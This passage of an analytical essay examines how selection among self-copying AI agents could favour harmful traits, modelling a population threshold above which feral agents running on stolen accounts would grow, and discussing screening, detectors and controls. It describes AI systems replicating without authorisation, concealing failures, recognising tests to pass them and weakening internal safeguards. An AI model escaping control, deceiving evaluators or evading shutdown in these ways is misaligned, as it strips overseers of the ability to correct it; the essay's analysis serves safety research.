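Some of these disagreements are conceptual, such as whether a company dropping a model that sells poorly counts as natural selection, or whether a model without interests can deceive. Researchers could agree on all the facts and still dispute these questions. They also disagree about how close current systems are to copying themselves with heritable variation, and shared definitions would not settle that.

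Müller and colleagues cite tests in which existing AI systems replicated themselves, in some cases without authorisation. They acknowledge that this ability didn't come from evolution, but argue that it permits a shift to an ecosystem scenario. That shift also requires heritable variation among the copies and enough computing power to sustain the lineage while people try to stop it. A system that copies its files once to another computer meets neither requirement. Still, copying lets AI systems reproduce without human control, so it deserves more attention than an equal gain on an ordinary benchmark.

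It is also uncertain how many generations dangerous traits would take to evolve. Boudry says thousands in his essay on the brooms and millions in his later reply. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems might modify themselves thousands of times an hour, and at 1,000 an hour a million generations would take about six weeks. But a modification counts as a generation of natural selection only if the modified system then spreads or fails. If each copy needed a day to find a server, pay for it and set up a successor, a thousand generations would take almost three years and a million would take about 2,700 years. Directed changes could reduce the number of generations, but nobody has measured by how much.

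The ancestors of feral AI would also matter. Müller and colleagues asked in their original paper whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had undergone natural selection in animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI systems have always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant experts already knew the possible routes to a pandemic, and stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone knew every route. His original point still has some force, because the first feral systems would inherit traits from ancestors that people had selected for obedience. But they would also inherit skill at programming and using computers, which no virus had when it first infected humans.

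### A population threshold

A single copy may have little chance of surviving outside human control, but a large group might do better by working together. In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka published a mathematical model of this possibility in *Ecology of AI Agents*. It draws on the Allee effect, named after the ecologist Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In a strong Allee effect, a population shrinks if it is below a certain size and grows if it is above it.

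Crawley and Tanaka count active AI systems that can help add more systems to the population. A copied file doesn't count until it runs and joins the effort. Agents may add members by copying themselves, by running a downloaded model on a stolen account, or by recruiting systems that are already running. Crawley and Tanaka say that OpenAI's agents recruited running systems when they attacked Hugging Face.

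In the simplest version, each of N agents tries independently to add others. An attempt takes an average time τ and succeeds with probability q, and each success adds κ agents on average. Over the same time, the population loses a fraction μ of its members because people shut them down or their resources run out. The population then changes at the rate:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows only if q, the probability of success, is greater than μ/κ, where μ is the fraction of agents lost per period and κ is the average number of agents added per success. If μ is 0.1 and κ is 0.5, q must be greater than 20 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of success, 16 agents add 0.8 and lose 1.6 per period, and 1,000 agents add 50 and lose 100. Both populations shrink by 5 per cent per period, regardless of size.

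In the collaborative version, the agents make one joint attempt in each period. Its probability of success, p(N), rises with the number of agents, and a success adds κN agents:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

To estimate p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat hacking as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further level of the tree multiplies the amount of work but solves the same fraction of the cases that remain unsolved. If N agents can do N times as much useful work as one, then:

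p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate that testers measured with N₀ agents, and β describes how much the agents gain from collaboration. Setting p(N) equal to the critical probability p* = μ/κ gives the threshold:

N* = N₀ × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − p*))^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, the critical probability is 20 per cent and β is 0.035. Doubling the number of agents then reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent of its previous value, but the threshold is still 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population shrink, although a population of 1,000 copies of the same agent would be expected to grow. The threshold is lower for more capable agents, and would fall to about 90 if 16 agents succeeded 15 per cent of the time.

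### How far the model can be trusted

The existence and size of the threshold depend on how well agents work together. Crawley and Tanaka repeat the calculation with less favourable assumptions about the amount of useful work:

| Assumption about useful work | Populations expected to grow |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to the number of agents | Above about 463 |
| Rises more slowly because agents duplicate work | Above about 1,714 |
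| Levels off because of a bottleneck in coordination | Above about 550 |
| Falls in large groups because of congestion | Between about 761 and 2,610 |

With a bottleneck and β below about 0.026, there is no threshold and every population shrinks. The model also assumes that the mix of agents stays the same, that computing power doesn't run short, and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. If defenders notice thousands of agents sooner than ten, μ rises with N and growth may stop.

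The main result depends especially on the assumption that a success adds agents in proportion to the existing population. This makes sense if the agents discover a method that each of them can use to start others. If they only gain access to one server with room for 50 agents, the success adds 50 whether 100 or 10,000 agents took part, while losses still grow with the population. Small populations might then grow and large ones shrink, the reverse of the main result.

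The threshold also describes the average outcome, which a few very successful populations can raise. With the loss and growth rates used above, a failed joint attempt shrinks the population by 10 per cent and a successful one enlarges it by 40 per cent. At 1,000 agents the chance of success is about 22 per cent, so the average population grows slightly. But a typical population, multiplied repeatedly by 0.9 and 1.4 in those proportions, shrinks slowly. It would need roughly 1,900 agents to grow.

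There is little evidence on the real value of β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a test of exploiting known software vulnerabilities, they obtained values from 0.025 to 0.069. With the other numbers in their example unchanged, this range puts the threshold between about 90 and 1,800 agents. Each fit uses only three points, and the test doesn't require agents to set up new members. Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that present populations are near a threshold, but they point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem, while its published results on multi-agent hacking stop at 16.

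The model describes growth without evolution because the agents don't vary in ways that affect their success. A population that ran downloaded models on stolen accounts could grow explosively even if no agent inherited anything from the agents that started it. If agents passed on their differences, the agents that added members faster or avoided deletion would become more common, which would raise κ or lower μ. The critical probability μ/κ would then fall, and a smaller group could survive the next attempt to remove it.

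## Ways to keep selection from favouring harm

The simplest safeguard is to screen out harmful variants before copying the rest. Screening makes harmful variants rarer, but it also changes which kinds of harm remain.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 variants of an agent. Eighty have a harmful trait that the screen catches 95 per cent of the time, such as deleting files without asking. Another 20 have a trait that it catches only 20 per cent of the time, such as concealing failures in rare situations. The screen also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the 900 harmless variants. If its errors are independent and survivors pass on their traits unchanged, the expected numbers are:

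| | Harmless | Easy to detect | Hard to detect | Harmful share of all variants | Hard-to-detect share of harmful variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 80 | 20 | 10% | 20% |
| After one screen | 855 | 4 | 16 | 2.3% | 80% |
| After two screens | 812 | 0.2 | 12.8 | 1.6% | 98% |
| After three screens | 772 | 0.01 | 10.2 | 1.3% | 99.9% |

Copying the survivors back up to 1,000 between rounds would not change the percentages. The first screen removes most of the harmful variants, but nearly all of those left for the second are of a kind it rarely catches. From then on, each round lowers the ratio of harmful to harmless variants by only about 16 per cent.

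It is optimistic to assume that errors are independent. If the screen misses a trait because it never creates the situation in which the trait appears, it will miss the trait in the copies too, and a second round will achieve nothing. A different test is often more useful than repeating the same one. For example, a test that caught 70 per cent of the hard-to-detect kind and 30 per cent of the other kind, with the same false-alarm rate, would cut the harmful share from 2.3 to 0.9 per cent.

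The table's figures also hold only if harmful variants gain no advantage elsewhere. Harmless variants pass the screen 95 per cent of the time and hard-to-detect harmful ones 80 per cent, so a hard-to-detect harmful trait spreads despite the screen if variants with it are copied over 19 per cent more often. Even without that advantage, if rewriting introduces the trait into one in a hundred harmless variants each round, its share settles at about 5 per cent, no matter how often the developer repeats the screen.

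### Rejecting models or training them to pass

Developers can also use a test to train a model, by including a penalty for failure in the loss that gradient descent reduces. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post by mattmacdermott on the Alignment Forum, explains why this is riskier than rejecting models that fail. In its example, 10 per cent of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. The test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones, but a tiny change to the weights would let any misaligned model pass.

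If the developer trained 1,000 models without using the test, 90 of the 100 aligned models would pass, and so would 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A developer who trains models one at a time and keeps the first that passes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of getting an aligned model. Since 18 per cent of models pass, this takes between five and six training runs on average.

With the penalty, gradient descent can make the tiny change and leave the model misaligned. The chance of an aligned model is then probably about 10 per cent, the same as without a test. This figure is a judgement, because nobody can be sure what path training would take.

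The post compares the two methods to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One asks passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first to succeed does speak French. The other puts the phrase and the prize on a poster, so people who speak no French can look up the translation and collect the money.

The 50 per cent result holds only if the developer draws each new model afresh. Selection with heredity violates this condition, because the next candidates are altered copies of those that passed. Ofria only deleted digital organisms, but over many generations his population still evolved to recognise the test. Ordinary model development falls between these cases. Developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score possible, not just a pass. According to the post, this can produce models that suit the test too closely,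 but the problem is much smaller in practice than when developers train on the test.

A commenter objected that training ideas may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that every idea works and a 90 per cent chance that none does. If the first model passes, it has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the second has a 10 per cent chance, and a third model that passes after two failures has about a 1 per cent chance. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes ignores the evidence from the earlier failures.

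Screening is also weak if aligned models are rare and the test is poor. If 1 per cent of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. Several independent tests can help. Two tests as good as the one in the original example would raise the chance of alignment from 50 to 90 per cent.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to the post, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment, and that some proxies are better used in training and others kept out of it. For example, training on a test might raise the share of aligned models from 10 to 30 per cent, but also lead misaligned models to pass half the time. A model that passes would then have a 44 per cent chance of being aligned, slightly less than before, but 62 per cent of models would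 pass instead of 18. Some developers would accept the slightly lower chance to avoid several expensive training runs.

### Tests kept out of the selection loop

A developer who uses every test to choose variants has no independent way to check whether the tests still work. Suppose the tests used for selection show that harmful behaviour fell from 10 to 1 per cent over twenty rounds, while a test not used for selection shows a fall from 10 to 8 per cent. Most of the apparent improvement probably came from variants getting better at passing the selection tests rather than becoming less harmful.

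The reserved test remains independent only if its results don't affect which variants multiply. If the developer discards a population that fails it and breeds new ones until one passes, the test has become part of the selection process. A better response is to look for the fault in the search or the screen, correct it, and use a new reserved test next time. This requires a lot of work, because good tests take time to build and each may work as a warning only once or twice.

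Tests reserved from selection can also fail along with the tests used for it, because a variant that recognises artificial situations may behave well in every test. Researchers could measure this shared weakness by training a model against one detection method and checking how much worse other methods become at finding the harmful behaviour that remains.

### Changing what the criterion rewards

Minimum safety conditions prevent a high capability score from making up for poor safety, but they also rule out some capable variants. An unsafe variant can still pass by luck. Suppose the pass mark is 80, a variant's true level is 75, and the test has a standard error of 5 points. The variant passes about 16 per cent of the time, but if the developer submits ten equally unsafe variants, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one passes. To reduce this risk, a developer can limit the number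 of attempts or raise the pass mark as attempts accumulate. Safety above the minimum doesn't improve a variant's chance of selection, so if safety lowers the task score, selection favours variants that barely pass.

Harris thinks replacing human judgement with objective criteria may reduce selection for deceiving evaluators, even if the measurements are noisy. In his additive model, letting human judgement still count for a tenth of the score would slow the spread of deception but not stop it.

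Objective criteria work only where a computer can check whether a system's output is what people want, which rules out most advice and much writing. Programs can also exploit the check, as those evolved by GenProg did. And people sometimes notice problems that no test covers, like the testers who felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off. But if these people could veto variants, selection would again partly favour variants that fool them. A developer could instead have them examine a random sample of variants and use what they find to improve the automated test, without letting them choose which variants are copied.

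### Changing the population and the number of rounds

When agents interact, a developer can test them with varied co-players to keep a strategy from succeeding by exploiting one type of partner, but the result depends on the proportion of each type. In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, an agent that always defects earns 50 points against partners that always cooperate, while tit-for-tat earns 30. In an equal mix of cooperators, defectors and tit-for-tat players, the defector still leads, averaging about 24.7 points to 23. If half the partners play tit-for-tat and the rest are split equally, tit-for-tat leads by about 24.8 to 22. Using more partners also requires more matches, and testing 100 variants with 20 partners each takes 2,000.

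Retaining diverse variants lets a developer switch to another if the leading one proves harmful. If ten lineages each have an independent 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault, the chance that all ten are faulty is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one is faulty is 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single lineage. Diversity therefore helps when the danger is every system failing at once, but increases the risk when one faulty system is enough to cause a catastrophe. It also gives little protection if the variants differ only in their scaffolds, because a fault in the shared language model affects them all. A developer who archives variants also has to exclude the harmful ones, or the archive will preserve them too.

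Running fewer rounds of selection gives small advantages less time to accumulate. Hendrycks notes that the speed of evolution depends on the number of generations, and that several AI generations could pass within minutes. Suppose 1 per cent of variants have a harmful trait that brings 10 per cent more copies per round. The trait's share grows to about 2.6 per cent after ten rounds and 54 per cent after fifty. Stopping at ten also gives up most of the improvement from a useful trait with the same advantage. Limiting rounds does not protect against strong selection, which made a trait universal in a single round in the opening example.

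### Central control of copying

These measures assume that the developer decides which variants multiply. In their paper on evolvable AI, Müller and colleagues recommend above all that humans keep central control over the reproduction of AI systems. This control must be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, because Müller and colleagues expect anything less to select for traits that help systems escape.

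The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes the paper's more specific proposals, which address the conditions for evolution. To control copying, a system would need a person's approval before deploying or hosting itself. To control heredity, reviewers would check adapters and merged models and trace their origins. Routine testing would penalise deception and so change what selection favours. The paper also calls for licences, staged releases, audits and ways to override a system.

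Complete control is impossible for models whose weights are already public. It may also be unnecessary for safety, because imperfect containment can still succeed. Centralisation is also dangerous because it gives great power to whoever is in charge. Hendrycks warns that a powerful group or repressive regime could build its own values into an advanced AI system and make them nearly impossible to reverse.

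### Assessing whether a system can evolve

Before regulators restrict copying, they need to know which systems to restrict. Rana and Singh therefore propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that checks a system for five properties. The table applies it to the ten coding agents from the opening example and to the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| Property | Ten coding agents | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
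| The system can replicate or start new instances without a person | No, the developer makes the copies | Yes, but only inside the experiment |
| Traits persist, for example in prompts, memories, adapters or code | Yes | Yes |
| Something produces new variants, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging | No | Yes, agents rewrite their own code |
| Rewards, benchmarks, market success, survival or evasion create selection pressure | Yes, the bug test | Yes, the coding benchmarks |
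| The system can act through browsers, command lines, cloud services, robots or the procedures of an institution | Yes, it runs commands | Yes, it runs commands |

The Darwin Gödel Machine has all five properties in some form, although it is still a breeder scenario. An assessor would need to grade the properties as well as list them. Starting a copy in a sealed environment, for example, should count for less than renting a server. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but don't say how strong each property must be, or how many a system must have, before controls apply.

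They make more definite recommendations about release. Agents should not acquire cloud resources or deploy themselves without supervision. Agents should also run in sandboxes, have their high-risk actions logged independently, and pass shutdown tests fixed in advance. These tests would check that an agent still accepts correction in conditions unlike those it was trained for.

### Lineage records and revocable variants

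Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records that include the reward models used in training and the deployment settings. If an adapter turned out to contain a harmful trait, the developer could look up every model that had inherited it. The records would also help separate the effects of selection from those of retraining.

One missing link in lineage records can hide a whole branch of descendants. If each developer in a chain records the parent correctly 90 per cent of the time, a chain of five generations is complete only 59 per cent of the time. Distillation may leave no link to the parent.

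Rana and Singh also want agent variants to be "signed and revocable". A developer can sign a variant by using a secret key to compute a code from its files. A server checks the code before running the variant, and the check fails if the files have changed. To revoke a variant, the developer adds it to a list that servers must refuse. These measures stop copies only on servers that perform the checks, so a criminal who has the files could still run them on a private computer.

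Signing is also awkward for agents that learn while they work. If the signature covers an agent's memory, every new memory invalidates it. If it doesn't, a harmful habit stored in memory can spread under a valid signature. One solution is to let an agent's memory change during a task but require a new review before anyone copies that memory to other agents.

Rana and Singh argue that existing frameworks, such as the European Union's AI Act and the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, don't by themselves identify when a system turns into a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection. They say these frameworks focus on matters such as intended use, capability, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. Such rules can still affect copying. For example, a cybersecurity requirement could stop an agent from installing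 itself on another server. Company frameworks can also cover part of the problem. OpenAI's requires safeguards for models with high capability in AI self-improvement, whether or not they form lineages.

### Objectives, internal safeguards and institutions

Hendrycks thinks that no single safeguard will be enough. He begins with the objectives people give AI systems, since an agent that pursues one value too hard may sacrifice the others. He suggests a "moral parliament", in which an AI system simulates a negotiation between moral theories and follows the parliament's decision. Each theory gets delegates according to how likely people think it is to be true, so one theory might get 40 per cent of the delegates and two others 30 per cent each. This makes extreme decisions less likely, but someone still has to choose the percentages.

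Good objectives can't remove all deception, because an agent may meet them only during testing. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected a test. He therefore also wants safeguards inside the system, such as an artificial conscience, a separate module that examines an agent's possible actions and blocks the unacceptable ones. Researchers could also inspect a neural network's internal workings, perhaps with the help of other networks.

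Selection can undermine these safeguards too. If the conscience is part of the scaffold that a search program may rewrite, variants with a weaker conscience may finish more tasks and leave more copies. Developers should keep the conscience out of the parts the program can change. A rule that an agent may state only what it believes can also fail, because selection could favour agents that overestimate how harmless their plans are.

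For whole populations of AI systems, Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a cooperating group that restrains any system that tries to seize power. It can work only while no single system is stronger than all the others together, and its members might collude against people. He also wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, where the authorities approve both new aircraft and changes to existing ones. Under similar rules for AI, a fine-tuned descendant of an approved system could need its own approval.

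### The cost of lost benefits

All these controls also stop some useful systems from spreading. In the screening example, the first round rejects 45 harmless variants and 80 harmful ones, or about 0.6 harmless variants for each harmful one. The second round rejects about 6 harmless variants for each harmful one, and the third about 15. If rejecting a harmless variant loses one unit of benefit, the third round is worthwhile only if each harmful variant would do more than about 15 units of damage. It would clearly be worthwhile to prevent a catastrophe, but might not be to prevent an irritating habit.

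Control also slows development. The Darwin Gödel Machine completed 80 rounds in two weeks, and a one-day wait for human approval in each round would have stretched this to about three months. Restrictions on published weights would prevent outsiders from studying models or adapting them to uses that the developer ignored. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues accept that evolvable AI could bring major opportunities. In their reply to Boudry, they describe a trade-off between utility and controllability, which implies that strict control may restrict the most useful systems most.

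The objection is strongest against controls that treat every copy alike. A developer could approve a whole search in advance, let it make thousands of copies in a sealed environment, and require a person's permission only before a variant leaves that environment. This would preserve most of the search's speed while limiting what a harmful variant could reach. But a company that waits for approval may still lose customers to one that doesn't, which is why Hendrycks urges companies and countries to agree on limits.
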